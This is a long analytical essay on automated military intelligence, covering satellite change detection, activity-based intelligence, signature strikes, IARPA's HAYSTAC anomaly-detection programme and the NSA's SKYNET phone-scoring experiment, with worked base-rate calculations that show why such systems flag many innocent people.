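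Shabibi's narrower conclusion, that there is no evidence early Maven reduced civilian harm, is better supported, but it is a weak finding because the data are as consistent with a modest benefit as with a modest harm. Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians in war, but these data neither support nor refute that claim.

A better test would compare strikes with and without detections from Maven, under the same rules and in the same months. Failing that, researchers could compare Somalia with another country where the rules changed at the same time but the software arrived later. Both tests need a record of which strikes used the software, and the Pentagon has not published one.

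## Automated change detection on commercial satellite images

Change detection software compares satellite pictures of the same place from different dates and flags the differences. A detector like Maven's can mark twelve lorries at a depot, but a comparison is needed to show whether they were there last week. Most of the ground in most pictures has not changed in any way that matters, so the software can save analysts a great deal of searching. However, no two satellite pictures are identical, and the software has to filter out differences that aren't worth an analyst's time. Agencies have also begun to use its output to decide where to point satellites, so if it misses a change, there may be no later picture in which anyone could find it.

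### How often satellites now look

Planet Labs, a Californian company, has more than 200 satellites in orbit, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Satellite companies restrict access to Middle East imagery amid Iran war*. Together, most of them photograph nearly all the world's land every day, at about three metres per pixel. That is sharp enough to show a new road, but a tank fills only two or three pixels.

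Vantor, called Maxar until October 2025, has only about ten satellites, but each pixel in their images covers ground about 30 centimetres across. Each day they photograph about 7 million square kilometres and can revisit the same place 12 to 15 times, according to the Russian site Takoe Kino, which summarises a SpaceNews report. These second-hand figures are plausible, and the area is nearly double what Maxar used to claim. Maxar once estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to review a day's images. At the same pace, reviewing the larger area would take more than 150 years.

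Seven million square kilometres is only about 5 percent of the world's land, so Vantor's customers have to choose where to point the cameras. BlackSky also sells frequent images of chosen sites, and companies such as ICEYE, Capella and Umbra sell radar images.

Frequent imaging matters most for things that move. Suppose a missile launcher spends six hours a day in the open, at unpredictable times. A satellite that passes once a day has a one in four chance of photographing it, while satellites that pass every two hours will photograph it three times, if the weather doesn't block their view. Vantor plans a constellation that would revisit a site every 15 minutes. According to NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, the agency's data could triple over five to ten years.

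### From two pictures to a ranked list

The software first has to align the pictures. It finds fixed points that appear in both, such as road junctions, and stretches one picture until the points coincide. Even small alignment errors create false changes. If a building 30 metres long and 20 metres wide is one metre out of place along its length, the comparison shows two false strips totalling 40 square metres, more than the area of a tank. Tall buildings also appear to lean away from the camera. A 20-metre building photographed from 25 degrees off vertical appears to lean by about nine metres, and it leans a different way in a picture taken from the other side.

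Next, the software adjusts brightness and colour so that unchanged ground looks roughly the same in both pictures. This doesn't remove shadows, which change length with the height of the sun. A ten-metre building casts a shadow six metres long when the sun is 60 degrees above the horizon, and 21 metres long when it is at 25 degrees. Comparing a picture taken in June with one from the previous June reduces the differences in shadows and crops, although a farmer may have planted a different crop.

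The simplest comparison subtracts one picture from the other and marks each pixel whose difference exceeds a threshold. A square kilometre contains about 11 million pixels at Vantor's resolution. If the random differences follow a bell curve and the threshold is three standard deviations, about 30,000 unchanged pixels will exceed it by chance. The software therefore ignores isolated pixels and keeps connected patches. It can also mask out clouds, water and farmland. It can require a change to persist in the next picture, which reduces false alarms but delays the warning. It then ranks the remaining changes for an analyst, perhaps by size or by distance from a known base.

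Each of these steps discards information. A mask over farmland filters out changes caused by harvesting, but it would also filter out a missile battery parked in a field.

### Pixels, objects and learned features

Subtracting pixels can reveal a change that nobody thought to look for, but it reacts to almost everything. It works better with a series of pictures. If a place has average brightness *m*₁ in *n*₁ earlier pictures and *m*₂ in *n*₂ later ones, with standard deviations *s*₁ and *s*₂, a standard test calculates

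*t* = (*m*₂ − *m*₁) / √(*s*₁²/*n*₁ + *s*₂²/*n*₂).

Suppose a building's radar brightness averages 10 over twelve satellite passes and 8 over the next four, with a standard deviation of 1 in both periods. A single reading of 8 would be mildly unusual, but a t-test comparing the two averages gives about −3.5, strong evidence of a change. In 2024 Ollie Ballinger, a researcher who works with open satellite data, published a test of this kind for detecting war damage in radar images from Sentinel-1, part of the European Union's free satellite programme, Copernicus. Because the test needs no labelled training images, it should transfer to a new country more easily than a trained detector.

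Another approach runs an object detector on both pictures and compares the results. This ignores changes in shadows and crops, but it combines the detector's errors from both pictures. If the detector finds 80 percent of aircraft, and its errors on the two dates are independent, it will find a parked aircraft on one date and miss it on the other 32 percent of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). At an airfield where ten aircraft have not moved, the software would report about three false arrivals or departures. It would also miss a newly dug trench if it had no category for trenches.

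Neural networks can instead learn how to compare two pictures. The same network converts each picture into lists of numbers, called features, and learns from labelled pairs to produce similar lists when only the light or season differs. Hao Chen and Zhenwei Shi released LEVIR-CD, a widely used public benchmark, in 2020. It contains 637 pairs of pictures of places in Texas, in which people marked the buildings that had appeared or disappeared. Their network scored about 87 out of 100 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. On S2Looking, a 2021 benchmark with 5,000 pairs from rural areas around the world, many photographed at a slant, the same design scored only about 46 even after retraining. The Texas score is therefore a poor guide to how well the network would find a new building at a remote base.

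Foundation models are larger networks that first learn from huge numbers of unlabelled pictures, for example by filling in hidden parts, and then need fewer labelled examples for a particular task. Business Today's *From Silicon Valley to orbit* describes CGEarthEye, which the Chinese satellite company Chang Guang trained on pictures from its Jilin-1 satellites, using 16 Nvidia processors, to help find aircraft, warships and military installations. PANGAEA, a comparison that Marsocci and colleagues published in December 2024, found that foundation models did not consistently outperform ordinary networks trained for a single task, although training on pictures of many more places should help them cope better with unfamiliar ones.

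### The search for missile sites in south-east China

In the best-known test of software on a wide-area search, Marcum and colleagues at the University of Missouri looked for surface-to-air missile sites in about 90,000 square kilometres along the Chinese coast in 2017. Their detector examined single images and did not compare dates, but the task was similar to change detection because an analyst had to find a few important places in a vast area.

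*Broad Area Search and Detection of Surface-to-Air Missile Sites* (2020), a follow-up study, restates the results. The software narrowed the search area to about 135 square kilometres, divided among roughly 2,100 candidate locations. People then checked the candidates in an average of 42 minutes, 81 times faster than a search by eye. That implies the search by eye took about 57 hours, so the 60 hours in many press accounts is probably rounded. Those accounts also report that the two methods were similarly accurate.

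Reviewers spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each candidate. The area has only 16 known sites, so at most about one in 130 candidates was real. Such low precision was tolerable because a missile site is large and often has a distinctive layout, and a person can dismiss a car park almost instantly. If each candidate took a minute to judge, reviewing all 2,100 would take 35 hours, and the filter would save much less time.

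Even the search by eye covered nearly 1,600 square kilometres an hour, compared with the roughly 120 a day implied by Maxar's estimate. People can search for one kind of large object far more quickly than they can examine everything in an image.

Two of the 16 sites were new discoveries from the 2017 search, which is good evidence that the software was useful. The follow-up combined detections of whole sites with detections of their parts, such as launch pads and missiles, and cut errors by more than 85 percent while still finding all 16. But with only 16 sites, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 17 percent, and a site that neither people nor software had ever found would not be counted as a miss.

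### One sensor directs another

A single constellation can't cover everything sharply, so operators use a detection by one sensor (the tip) to decide where another should look (the cue). If a ship stops broadcasting its position, for example, a radar satellite might search the area and find a hull of the right length, and an optical satellite might then take a sharp picture to identify it. In *Sensing the Threat*, Pierson (2026), a former director for analysis at NGA, describes an automated system that kept watch on a container ship after signs of suspicious activity. Planet Labs sells the components of such a system together. In November 2026, it announced that a European defence customer had expanded a contract for daily monitoring and high-resolution pictures on request.

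NGA sends automated tip-offs to analysts, collection systems and the people who run those systems. It also plans a service that will continuously offer options to collection managers, who decide where to point satellites. Busy managers may accept these options without much scrutiny.

This gives the filter considerably more influence. When software discards a tile, the agency still has the picture and can examine it a year later, but if a coarse sensor misses the first sign of activity, nobody may ever take the sharp picture. The pattern can also reinforce itself. A site that satellites photograph twelve times a day has twelve times as many chances to produce a false alarm as one they photograph once, and each alarm may prompt more pictures. Sites with little recorded activity stay that way partly because nobody is looking at them. Reserving some pictures for places without a tip would help,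 but would leave some tips unanswered.

### Slow changes, stale baselines and decoys

Software that compares each picture only with the previous one can miss gradual growth. Suppose a base expands by 2 percent a month and the software flags only changes of at least 10 percent. No monthly comparison will flag the expansion, although the base will be 27 percent larger after a year. Comparing each picture with several older ones catches this but also gives analysts more changes to review.

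The baseline, the picture or record that represents normal conditions, can cause other errors. If the baseline image shows a port during an exercise, the software may treat 40 extra vehicles as normal. If the software updates the baseline after every pass, it soon treats a missile battery that stays for a week as normal too. An agency may also keep using an old description of a site after the site's purpose has changed, as seems to have happened with the school in Minab, Iran, that a missile struck in February 2026.

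An enemy can exploit these weaknesses. Satellite orbits are predictable, so crews can hide equipment before a pass. They can also put out cheap decoys, which need to fool an analyst only briefly if enough of them rank above the real launcher.

Pierson considers the technology mature and blames institutions for its slow adoption, partly because approval procedures freeze models that need constant updates. She also warns that models trained on fixed data may quickly become obsolete as adversaries modify equipment and use deception. A good test result may therefore not stay valid for long.

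### Buying detections instead of pictures

NGA increasingly buys analysis from companies as well as images. Under two contracts, Luno A (awarded in 2024, with a ceiling of $290 million) and Luno B (2025, $200 million), groups of companies compete to supply analysis such as detected objects and changes at sites of interest. This saves NGA some of the work of searching images. But a company that delivers only detections also sets the detection threshold and keeps the images it did not flag, so NGA would need a right to inspect those images to find out what the company had missed.

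### When the supplier withholds the pictures

Journalists and researchers outside government depend even more on suppliers. CBS News' *Satellite companies curb access to Mideast imagery* (2026) describes how satellite pictures helped them establish, early in the 2026 Iran war, that a strike had damaged the school at Minab as well as a neighbouring naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Planet was already delaying new pictures of the region by four days. It extended the delay to two weeks from 9 March and said that no government had ordered this. TheWrap's *Satellite Company Halts Distribution of Images That Help Press Cover Iran War* reports that in April Planet said it would withhold new pictures until the conflict ended, except for some released case by case, this time citing a request from the US government. Vantor also restricted access but attributed this to its own policies.

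Planet later released about 250,000 pictures of some 800 places in Iran, taken between early March and the end of June, according to a BBC report relayed by the South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo. The BBC's verification team concentrated on the areas around Isfahan and Bushehr. Pictures of Iraq, Lebanon, Israel and Gaza remained restricted. By late November Planet had partly restored access to the region, according to Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026), which summarises an opinion piece by Ballinger and the journalist Zach Toombs.

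American officials reasonably feared that Iran would use the pictures to attack American troops, but Iran had other sources. It had bought a satellite from the Jilin-1 constellation in 2024 and used it to watch American bases, according to leaked documents cited by Business Today. Kevin O'Connell, a former head of the US Office of Space Commerce, said that Chinese and other competitors quickly offered pictures of the places American companies had stopped covering. Victoria Samson of the non-profit Secure World Foundation argued in *'It probably will start a precedent'* that the policy seemed to affect the American public's understanding more than the battlefield. A short delay would protect troops on the move while letting outsiders assess damage. The case for withholding months of pictures is much weaker, especially when the company's largest customer is a party to the war.

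Newsrooms turned to Copernicus. Internazionale's *Se si spengono i satelliti* (2026) reports that *The Economist* checked destruction in Ukraine with a method that researchers at Oregon State University had used on Sentinel-1 data to estimate earthquake damage in Venezuela. But the sharpest free optical images have pixels ten metres wide, small enough to show a flattened district but not a vehicle.

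Copernicus has restrictions too. In July the EU agreed to an American request to delay pictures of the Gulf of Oman by 24 hours. According to Antena 3's *UE întârzie, la cererea SUA, publicarea imaginilor din Golful Oman* (2026), the head of a French analysis company had praised Copernicus two months earlier for operating without restriction. Williams (2026), writing for the investigative group Bellingcat in *EU Satellite Imagery Delayed Over Gaza and Parts of West Bank*, found that a similar delay had already covered Gaza, parts of the West Bank and the eastern Mediterranean since 28 March. When Israeli forces demolished homes in Hebron in October, pictures of the western half of the city became available a day late.

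Nobody had announced that delay. Bellingcat found it by comparing when the satellites took each picture with when it became available. On 5 November the European Commission confirmed that restrictions existed but did not say which territories they covered or when they would end, according to Libnanews' *Satellite images* (2026).

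## Activity-based intelligence and pattern-of-life analysis

Object detection and change detection work only when a target looks different from its surroundings. The people who planted roadside bombs in Iraq and Afghanistan drove ordinary cars and lived in ordinary houses. Kepner, a researcher at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, observed that such targets stay in plain sight for days or months and are distinguishable only by their behaviour, such as where they go and whom they meet.

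Activity-based intelligence is a method for finding people by their behaviour. Analysts record what happens across a wide area and search the recording when they have a reason to. They also study the routine movements and contacts of a person, vehicle or place, called its pattern of life, and look for departures from it. The method eases data overload because nobody has to watch most of the recording. But when analysts observe enough people, some will seem connected or out of place by chance, and the United States has killed people on this kind of evidence without knowing their names.

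### Four principles

Chandler Atwood's *Activity-Based Intelligence* (2015) sets out four principles. Patrick Biltgen and Stephen Ryan also teach them in *Activity-Based Intelligence: Principles and Applications* (2016), which Trajectory Magazine's *Demystifying ABI* describes as the first public textbook on the subject.

One principle is to tag every item of data with a place and time, preferably when it is collected. An analyst can then search for what happened near a certain house on Tuesday night and retrieve an intercepted call, a photograph and an informant's report together.

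Activity-based intelligence also combines data before anyone analyses a single source in detail. Agencies usually have imagery and signals specialists write separate reports, which somebody else combines at the end. Atwood illustrates the problem with the chemical attack in Syria on 21 August 2013. In the three days before the attack, American agencies collected intelligence from informants, intercepts and images that they later associated with preparations for it. An imagery analyst working alone might have dismissed activity at a site as routine, but would have looked again after seeing an intercept about an order to use chemical weapons.

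Analysts should also treat all sources as potentially equal. Atwood still expects them to allow for each source's errors, so this mainly means keeping a tip that covers a whole city alongside one with exact coordinates. The remaining principle is that old data can answer new questions. For example, a recording that seemed worthless when it was made may later show who dug up a road before an explosion.

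When analysts search for known objects, they start with a list of things to find. This approach worked well against the Soviet Union, whose bomber aircraft and missile batteries had recognisable shapes and followed written procedures. In activity-based intelligence, analysts start with a place or an event and try to find out who was there. This can identify a bomber in an ordinary car, but it can also implicate anybody who was nearby.

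Atwood suggests that the Pentagon could save staff by no longer exploiting about 80 percent of what it collects and concentrating on the pertinent 20 percent. The 80 percent figure comes from a conference presentation and is hard to reconcile with RAND's finding that as little as 5 percent of surveillance data reached the Navy analysts who needed them. A larger problem is that someone must know which 20 percent is pertinent before anyone has analysed it. Analysts can know this when they are investigating an explosion. The Syrian example is less convincing, because Atwood already knew the date of the attack and therefore which three days to search.

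### Recording a whole city

A Predator's camera views an area of about 100 metres by 100, according to Atwood. Gorgon Stare, a set of cameras that the US Air Force mounted on Reaper drones from 2011, covered four kilometres by four, about 1,600 times the area. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the Air Force's intelligence chief said Gorgon Stare recorded at a lower frame rate than ordinary drone video.

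The second version of Gorgon Stare used ARGUS-IS, a sensor from BAE Systems and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. According to FlightGlobal's *Sierra Nevada fields ARGUS-IS upgrade to Gorgon Stare*, the sensor combines 368 five-megapixel cameras into one image of about 1.8 billion pixels, covering up to 100 square kilometres. Defense Media Network gives the coverage as 8 by 8 kilometres, at 20 centimetres per pixel and five images a second. The two sets of figures are compatible, because 64 square kilometres at that resolution takes 1.6 billion pixels, and a higher aircraft would cover more ground in less detail. Gorgon Stare's manufacturer, Sierra Nevada Corporation, now advertises 8.1 billion pixels in *Gorgon Stare Benefits & Features*.

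ARGUS-IS captured images of 1.8 billion pixels. At five images a second and one byte per pixel, that is about 32 terabytes an hour before compression. A defence official told AFCEA, an American association for military communications, that no data link could carry the full image. ARGUS-IS instead transmitted some 64 video windows, which users could point and zoom. If each window had 640 by 480 pixels, all 64 would have carried about 1 percent of the image. People could see the rest only by going back to the recording.

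JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, concluded in *Data Analysis Challenges* (2008) that storing such data was manageable, but getting the right data to the analyst who needed them was harder. Storing everything therefore delays the demand on analysts' attention until someone has a question.

"Everything" is also an exaggeration. Standard video compression reduces the data by a factor of about 30, which would bring the 32 terabytes down to about one. Persistics, software from the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, reduced raw wide-area video by a factor of 1,000, AFCEA reports. It compresses features that do not change, which its developers consider unimportant, according to Science & Technology Review, the laboratory's magazine. This is sensible for tracking cars, but it filters the data before any analyst has asked a question.

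### From a bomb back to a house

Suppose a bomb explodes at a road junction at nine on Thursday morning, in a city that a wide-area camera has recorded all week. Analysts mark the place and play the recording backwards. They find that a car stopped there for four minutes at ten past two on Wednesday morning, and that two people got out. At 20 centimetres per pixel, the car is about 22 pixels long and a person is two or three pixels across, so the analysts can't read a number plate or recognise a face.

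The analysts trace the car back to the walled house where it was parked on Tuesday, and forward to another part of the city. Next they list every vehicle that visited the house that week and trace where each one went. A search of other sources by place and time might show that a phone was active near both the junction and the house, and might also find an informant's year-old report about deliveries to the same street. The analysts can then ask a Predator crew to watch the house, or a ground unit to search it.

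John Marion, who worked on early systems of this kind, gives a similar account in Aviation Today's *Persistence on Patrol* (2013). Users store images of a city-sized area and, after somebody finds a bomb, "go back in time and figure out where things went". The US Army's Constant Hawk cameras helped troops trace and catch people who planted bombs, according to Defense Industry Daily's *Walking Back the Cat*.

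Analysts tracing a car can lose it at any busy junction. Marion describes a camera that takes a couple of pictures a second. At 50 kilometres an hour, a car moves seven metres between pictures, more than its own length, so analysts can easily confuse two similar cars in traffic. If they have a 98 percent chance of following the right car through each junction, their chance of still following it after 30 junctions is about 55 percent. They can replay the footage where they are unsure.

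A trace also begins after the explosion. Fogarty, an Army official quoted in Trajectory Magazine's *A Better Toolbox*, wanted commanders to get intelligence soon enough to act on it, because otherwise they would "shoot behind the rabbit". One way to get ahead of the bombers is to have software look for suspicious connections before an attack.

### How chance connects fifty pairs of vehicles

Sonoma, another Livermore system, could track 8,000 moving objects over a small city, and Science & Technology Review's *Surveillance on the Fly* describes using it to connect known targets with unknown ones. The number of possible connections grows much faster than the number of vehicles. There are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs among *n* vehicles, so 10,000 vehicles form 49,995,000 pairs.

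Suppose that every vehicle stops at one of 1,000 places each night, and that the software links two vehicles if they stop at the same place as each other on each of two nights. If drivers chose at random, the probability of a link for any pair would be 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. Among 50 million pairs, the software would link about 50 by chance, even though a one-in-a-million coincidence sounds like overwhelming evidence of a meeting.

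If a group of bombers uses five cars, those cars form ten pairs. Even if the software links all ten pairs, five out of six of the links it finds will be coincidences. Repeating the test for every two consecutive nights in a month would produce about 1,450 chance links.

The same test is far more reliable when analysts start from one car they have good reason to suspect. That car can form only 9,999 pairs, so the expected number of chance links is 0.01. Tracing vehicles from an explosion is therefore much less likely to produce false links than searching a whole city for suspicious pairs, even with identical cameras and software.

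Real drivers do not choose their destinations at random, so some meet repeatedly for ordinary reasons. Twenty people who work nights at a bakery make 190 pairs, and the software will link all of them. Requiring a third or fourth meeting would remove most of the coincidental links but keep all of those between the bakery workers. An analyst has to know that the building is a bakery to dismiss those links.

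### Who decides what is normal

*Integrating Activity Predictions in Knowledge Graphs* (2025), a paper on describing activities in a form software can use, treats a pattern of life as an observable regularity in what people do. Its examples include a morning routine, a convoy's travel and a guard patrol. A family and an armed group can both have a pattern of life, so someone still has to decide which patterns, or departures from them, are suspicious.

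"Normal" can mean what this person usually does, what similar people do, or what usually happens in this place. A nurse who works nights looks unusual compared with her neighbours, even though those hours are normal for her. If software compares people only with their own past behaviour, a man who has built bombs every day for a year will look normal.

In *IBAD*, Azarijoo, Krumm and Shahabi (2026) show how software can learn a definition of normal behaviour. They divided each day in a 2017 American travel survey into time slots with labels such as home, work or education. A statistical model then found six typical days, including a nine-to-five working day, a student's day and a day at home. The software describes each person as a mixture of these and flags days that the mixture does not explain. Their examples of anomalies include a schoolteacher who visits an industrial zone on a workday.

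Before the software was trained, the researchers chose the activity labels and the number of typical days, and decided to count any time without a reported activity as time at home. They report that the typical days carry over well between places and populations. A war is a harder test, because people change their routes to avoid checkpoints, move in with relatives and gather for funerals.

In Afghanistan, foreigners who knew little about local life often decided what was normal. They took dawn prayers in Uruzgan and water containers in Kabul as signs of a threat. Anyone who checked a longer recording would have seen that both were common.

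### Signature strikes

In a signature strike, the attackers do not know who the target is, but the target's behaviour fits a pattern they associate with terrorism. Examples in *What's Wrong with "Signature Strikes"?* include carrying weapons at a place terrorists are known to visit and communicating with known terrorists. In Geographical Imaginations' *Targeted killings and signature strikes* (2012), the geographer Derek Gregory writes that President Obama inherited the practice in Pakistan, let it continue, and authorised it in Yemen in April 2012. Gregory adds that a sustained pattern of life, observed on video and analysed partly by algorithms, had become a frequent trigger for these strikes.

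American officials defended drone strikes in general as lawful, both as self-defence and as part of a war against al-Qaeda. The best argument for signature strikes follows from the claim of war. Soldiers rarely know the names of the people they shoot at, and the law allows them to attack members of an enemy force without knowing their names. If a group is loading rockets onto a launcher, knowing who they are would add very little to the case for attacking them.

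Most signatures are weaker evidence than that. Carrying a rifle, unlike wearing a uniform, does not show which side someone is on in a region where many civilians own rifles. As with the white Corollas in Kabul, the innocent people who match a signature can easily outnumber the fighters who do. The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller wrote that the vast majority of American drone attacks had been signature strikes, and he argued that each signature needs separate legal assessment. In his view, transporting weapons might justify an attack, but being an adult man in an area of terrorist activity could not.

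Contact with militants is an especially unreliable signature of militancy in people who oppose them. E-International Relations' *Death by Data* describes Salem, a Yemeni killed by a drone in 2012, probably in a signature strike, days after he had preached against al-Qaeda. A preacher who argues with militants may well have to meet them, and from the air that meeting can look like any other meeting with militants.

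The philosopher Grégoire Chamayou objects that analysts treat a persistent departure from a normal pattern of activity as grounds to kill someone whose name they do not know, as Geographical Imaginations' *Under American Skies* explains. Combining several kinds of evidence helps answer this objection only if the kinds are independent, and a phone, a car and a visit to the same house may all reflect one innocent friendship.

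Mistakes are also hard to discover afterwards. In *Activity-Based Intelligence*, Kimminau (2015), an Air Force intelligence official, imagines an analyst assessing a strike on a wanted man. The man's communications have stopped and a vehicle has driven away with a body, so the analyst is confident that he was injured or killed. But his phone might equally have stopped because he had lent it to the person who died. Analysts who use the same kind of evidence to choose a target and to judge the result can easily make the same mistake both times.

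### Automated versions in 2025 and 2026

Software can now look for unusual movement across a whole population. In May 2023 the US intelligence agencies' research organisation, IARPA, announced a 44-month programme called HAYSTAC to model normal movement around the world and raise an alert when "concerning anomalies emerge". The NSA had earlier scored people from their phone records, but HAYSTAC also covers data from vehicles, roads and connected devices.

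HAYSTAC teams simulate a population, insert unusual movements, and challenge other teams to find them. IARPA's *HAYSTAC* (2025) sets goals of detecting 80 percent of anomalous activity and of generating movements so normal-looking that detectors find only 10 percent of them. The second goal makes the test harder, but anyone with such a generator could use it to plan a journey that the detectors would miss.

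*Hyperspectral Trajectory Image for Multi-Month Trajectory Anomaly Detection* (Rahman, Gudavalli and colleagues, 2026), funded by IARPA, arranges each person's movements in a grid, with a row for each day and a column for each time of day. A neural network compares slots along a row to find odd episodes within a day, and down a column to find breaks in routine. The score is precision averaged over all levels of recall, so random guessing scores about the share of people who are anomalous. The network scored a perfect 1.00 in a simulated Tokyo, where 46 percent of people were anomalous, but 0.65 in a simulated Los Angeles, where 0.47 percent were.

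A score of 0.65 is more than 100 times better than guessing, but real bombers are much rarer than one person in 200. At a threshold where precision and recall were both 65 percent in the Los Angeles test, the software's false-alarm rate would be about 0.17 percent. In a city of a million people with ten bombers, software with the same recall and false-alarm rate would flag six or seven bombers and about 1,700 innocent people.

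The anomalies the network found in Tokyo were not obviously sinister. One simulated person spent a day visiting new places, many of them near nightclubs and theatres. Another hardly moved for most of a weekday morning. A third crossed the city slowly and stopped near schools and religious buildings, which Rahman and colleagues describe as "methodical movement". These flags counted as correct because a separate team had inserted the behaviour as an anomaly. In a real city, the explanations could be a holiday, an illness and a parent choosing a school. Rahman and colleagues do not claim that the software's predictions alone are suitable for consequential decisions about individuals, and they leave open how well it would work when people move house or change their routines.

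## Scoring people from phone records: the NSA's SKYNET and later systems

Mobile phones make pattern-of-life analysis possible without a camera. Phone companies log which mast each phone connects to and which numbers it calls, so they have a rough record of most adults' movements and contacts. Around 2012 the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, used such records in a programme called SKYNET, which scored about 55 million phones in Pakistan by how closely their owners behaved like al-Qaeda couriers. According to Israeli intelligence officers, the Israeli army used scores from a system called Lavender to choose people to bomb in Gaza.

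SKYNET and Lavender seem to have used related statistical methods, and both could mark thousands of innocent people. The NSA probably treated SKYNET's scores as leads for analysts to investigate. If the Israeli officers' account is right, Lavender's scores came much closer to determining who would be attacked.

### How SKYNET scored a phone

Most public knowledge of SKYNET comes from two slide presentations that Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked to journalists. The more detailed one, the NSA's *SKYNET* (2015), dates from June 2012 and describes an experiment in finding couriers for al-Qaeda's senior leaders. The Intercept published it in May 2015 with the other presentation, which covers the wider programme.

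The team started with phones seen in Pakistan that had not left Pakistan or Afghanistan. For each phone it calculated 80 features, which are numbers summarising the owner's travel and calls. One was the number of different masts the phone had used, which was higher for known couriers than for typical Pakistanis. The companion presentation, also published by The Intercept, lists other signs the NSA looked for, including overnight trips, visits to airports, frequent changes of SIM card, and phones that only received calls. Each has innocent explanations. For example, people who can't afford credit may use their phones mainly to receive calls.

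The team could in principle find a courier who had never phoned a known suspect, because it did not work by tracing calls from known suspects. Its first detector averaged the known couriers' features and searched for phones close to that average. This worked badly, so the team switched to a random forest.

A random forest is a large collection of decision trees. Each tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about a phone, such as whether it used more than 40 masts last week, and ends with a vote for "courier" or "not a courier". A training program selects the questions that best separate known couriers' phones from others. It builds each tree from a different random sample of the phones and a random set of features, so the trees make different mistakes. If 350 of 500 trees vote "courier", the phone scores 0.7.

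The NSA compared seven known courier phones with 100,000 phones picked at random, whose owners it assumed were innocent. To get more examples of courier phones, it then searched its own reports for the word "courier" and added the mobile numbers in those reports that had "interesting" travel patterns.

### What the error rates mean for 55 million phones

The slides give the false-alarm rate (the share of harmless phones wrongly flagged) at a threshold where the software misses half the known couriers. The table applies these rates to 55 million phones. Its last column uses an invented figure of 100 phones belonging to couriers, of which the software would find 50.

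| Method | False-alarm rate | Harmless phones flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% | 27.5 million | 1 in 550,000 |
| Average of known couriers, all features | 20% | 11 million | 1 in 220,000 |
| Random forest, seven couriers | 0.18% | 99,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Random forest, with phones from reports added | 0.008% | 4,400 | 1 in 90 |

Even at a false-alarm rate of 0.008 percent, 89 of every 90 flags would be wrong. The result depends heavily on the number of couriers. With 1,000 of them, about one flag in ten would be right, and with ten, about one in 880. These figures count phones. Nextgov's *Did NSA’s Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* (2016) counts the 99,000 as people, but one person may own several phones, especially a courier who keeps changing them.

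A list with one correct flag in 90 could still be very useful. If an analyst spent an hour on each of the 4,450 flags, the agency would find a courier for every 89 hours of work, a small effort if the courier leads to somebody like Osama bin Laden. The CIA found bin Laden's hiding place in Pakistan by tracking a courier, partly through phone calls (The Intercept, 2015). Using the same list to choose targets for air strikes would be catastrophic, because nearly everybody on it would be innocent.

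### Why seven couriers are too few

A forest trained on only six couriers can easily learn coincidences. Suppose a feature splits Pakistani phones in half and has nothing to do with being a courier. The chance that all six couriers fall in the same half is 1 in 32. With 80 such features, two or three would appear to characterise couriers by luck.

The team tested the forest by holding out each courier in turn, training on the other six and checking how the missing one scored. This is a sensible way to use scarce examples, but it leaves the recall very uncertain. If the forest finds four of seven couriers, its true recall could plausibly be from 18 to 90 percent, and that range assumes the seven are typical. The NSA may have known about these seven because they used similar routes or worked for the same people, and the test does not show whether the forest could find couriers who behave differently.

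The 0.008 percent figure corresponds to about eight of the 100,000 random phones. Adding the phones from NSA reports cut the false-alarm rate by a factor of more than 20, but it worsened the mean reciprocal rank from about 1/10 to 1/14. This measure is the average of one divided by each courier's place in the ranking. There were only seven couriers, so one slipping from second place to third would account for most of the fall.

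Patrick Ball, a data scientist at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, raised a more serious problem in an article that Ars Technica published in February 2016. He said that if the NSA trained and tested its model on the same records, its assessment of the model was worthless, as Nextgov reports. The slides show that the NSA kept the couriers it tested out of the training data. It is unclear whether it did the same with the random phones. If the same 100,000 phones were used to train the forest as examples of harmless phones, it would give them low scores in the test, and the false-alarm rate among the other 55 million could be much higher than the measured rate.

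The NSA also ran the forest on all 55 million phones, which gave it some evidence beyond the test. It was already monitoring 21 of the 500 highest-scoring phones, compared with an expected 0.64 in a random sample of 500. The team took this as a sign that it was on the right track.

The difference is large, but it is weak evidence that the forest was finding couriers. The expected figure implies that the NSA was monitoring roughly 70,000 of the phones, far more than al-Qaeda's leaders could have needed to carry their messages. The top results seen by The Intercept included members of Pakistan's intelligence service and one person described only as a "Sikh Extremist". The slides also don't make clear whether the team had removed its training phones from the list. The NSA was probably already monitoring many of those phones, and the forest would tend to rank them highly because it was trained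 on them.

### Ahmad Zaidan

One slide names Ahmad Muaffaq Zaidan, Islamabad bureau chief of the Qatari broadcaster Al Jazeera, as the probable owner of the highest-scoring phone among those that had travelled to both Peshawar and Lahore. The slide labels him a member of al-Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood and notes that he works for Al Jazeera.

Zaidan "absolutely" denied belonging to either group. He had interviewed bin Laden several times, and his job required him to travel to dangerous places and contact militants. The Intercept reported that the NSA's information appeared to reflect a journalist's normal contact with sources. The Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ, 2015) cited that report and warned that treating such work as evidence of terrorism could deter reporting in Pakistan, where journalists routinely interview militants. Peter Bergen, a journalist who had also interviewed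 bin Laden, told The Intercept that by this standard any journalist who spent time with al-Qaeda would be suspect.

Zaidan already had a number in the government's database of suspected terrorists, so SKYNET did not discover him. The presentation apparently used him to show that the software worked, since it had given a high score to the phone of someone already under suspicion. But the watch list and the score may both have reflected his reporting, in which case their agreement shows only that two methods can make the same mistake.

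Zaidan's score was still somewhat informative, because his movements probably did resemble a courier's and he did have access to al-Qaeda's leaders. In letters that American forces later found at his compound, bin Laden worried that somebody might track journalists, Zaidan in particular, to a meeting. Whatever the objections to spying on the press, an analyst looking for bin Laden could therefore have had reason to watch Zaidan without any reason to think he was a terrorist, a distinction the slide's label leaves out.

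### Did SKYNET's scores lead to drone strikes?

The Ars Technica article, by Christian Grothoff and J. M. Porup, suggested that SKYNET might be killing thousands of innocent people. Privacy International's *NSA SKYNET may have killed thousands of innocent people* summarises the argument. Drone strikes had killed between 2,500 and 4,000 people in Pakistan since 2004, most of whom the US government had classified as extremists. Ball called the NSA's method "ridiculously optimistic".

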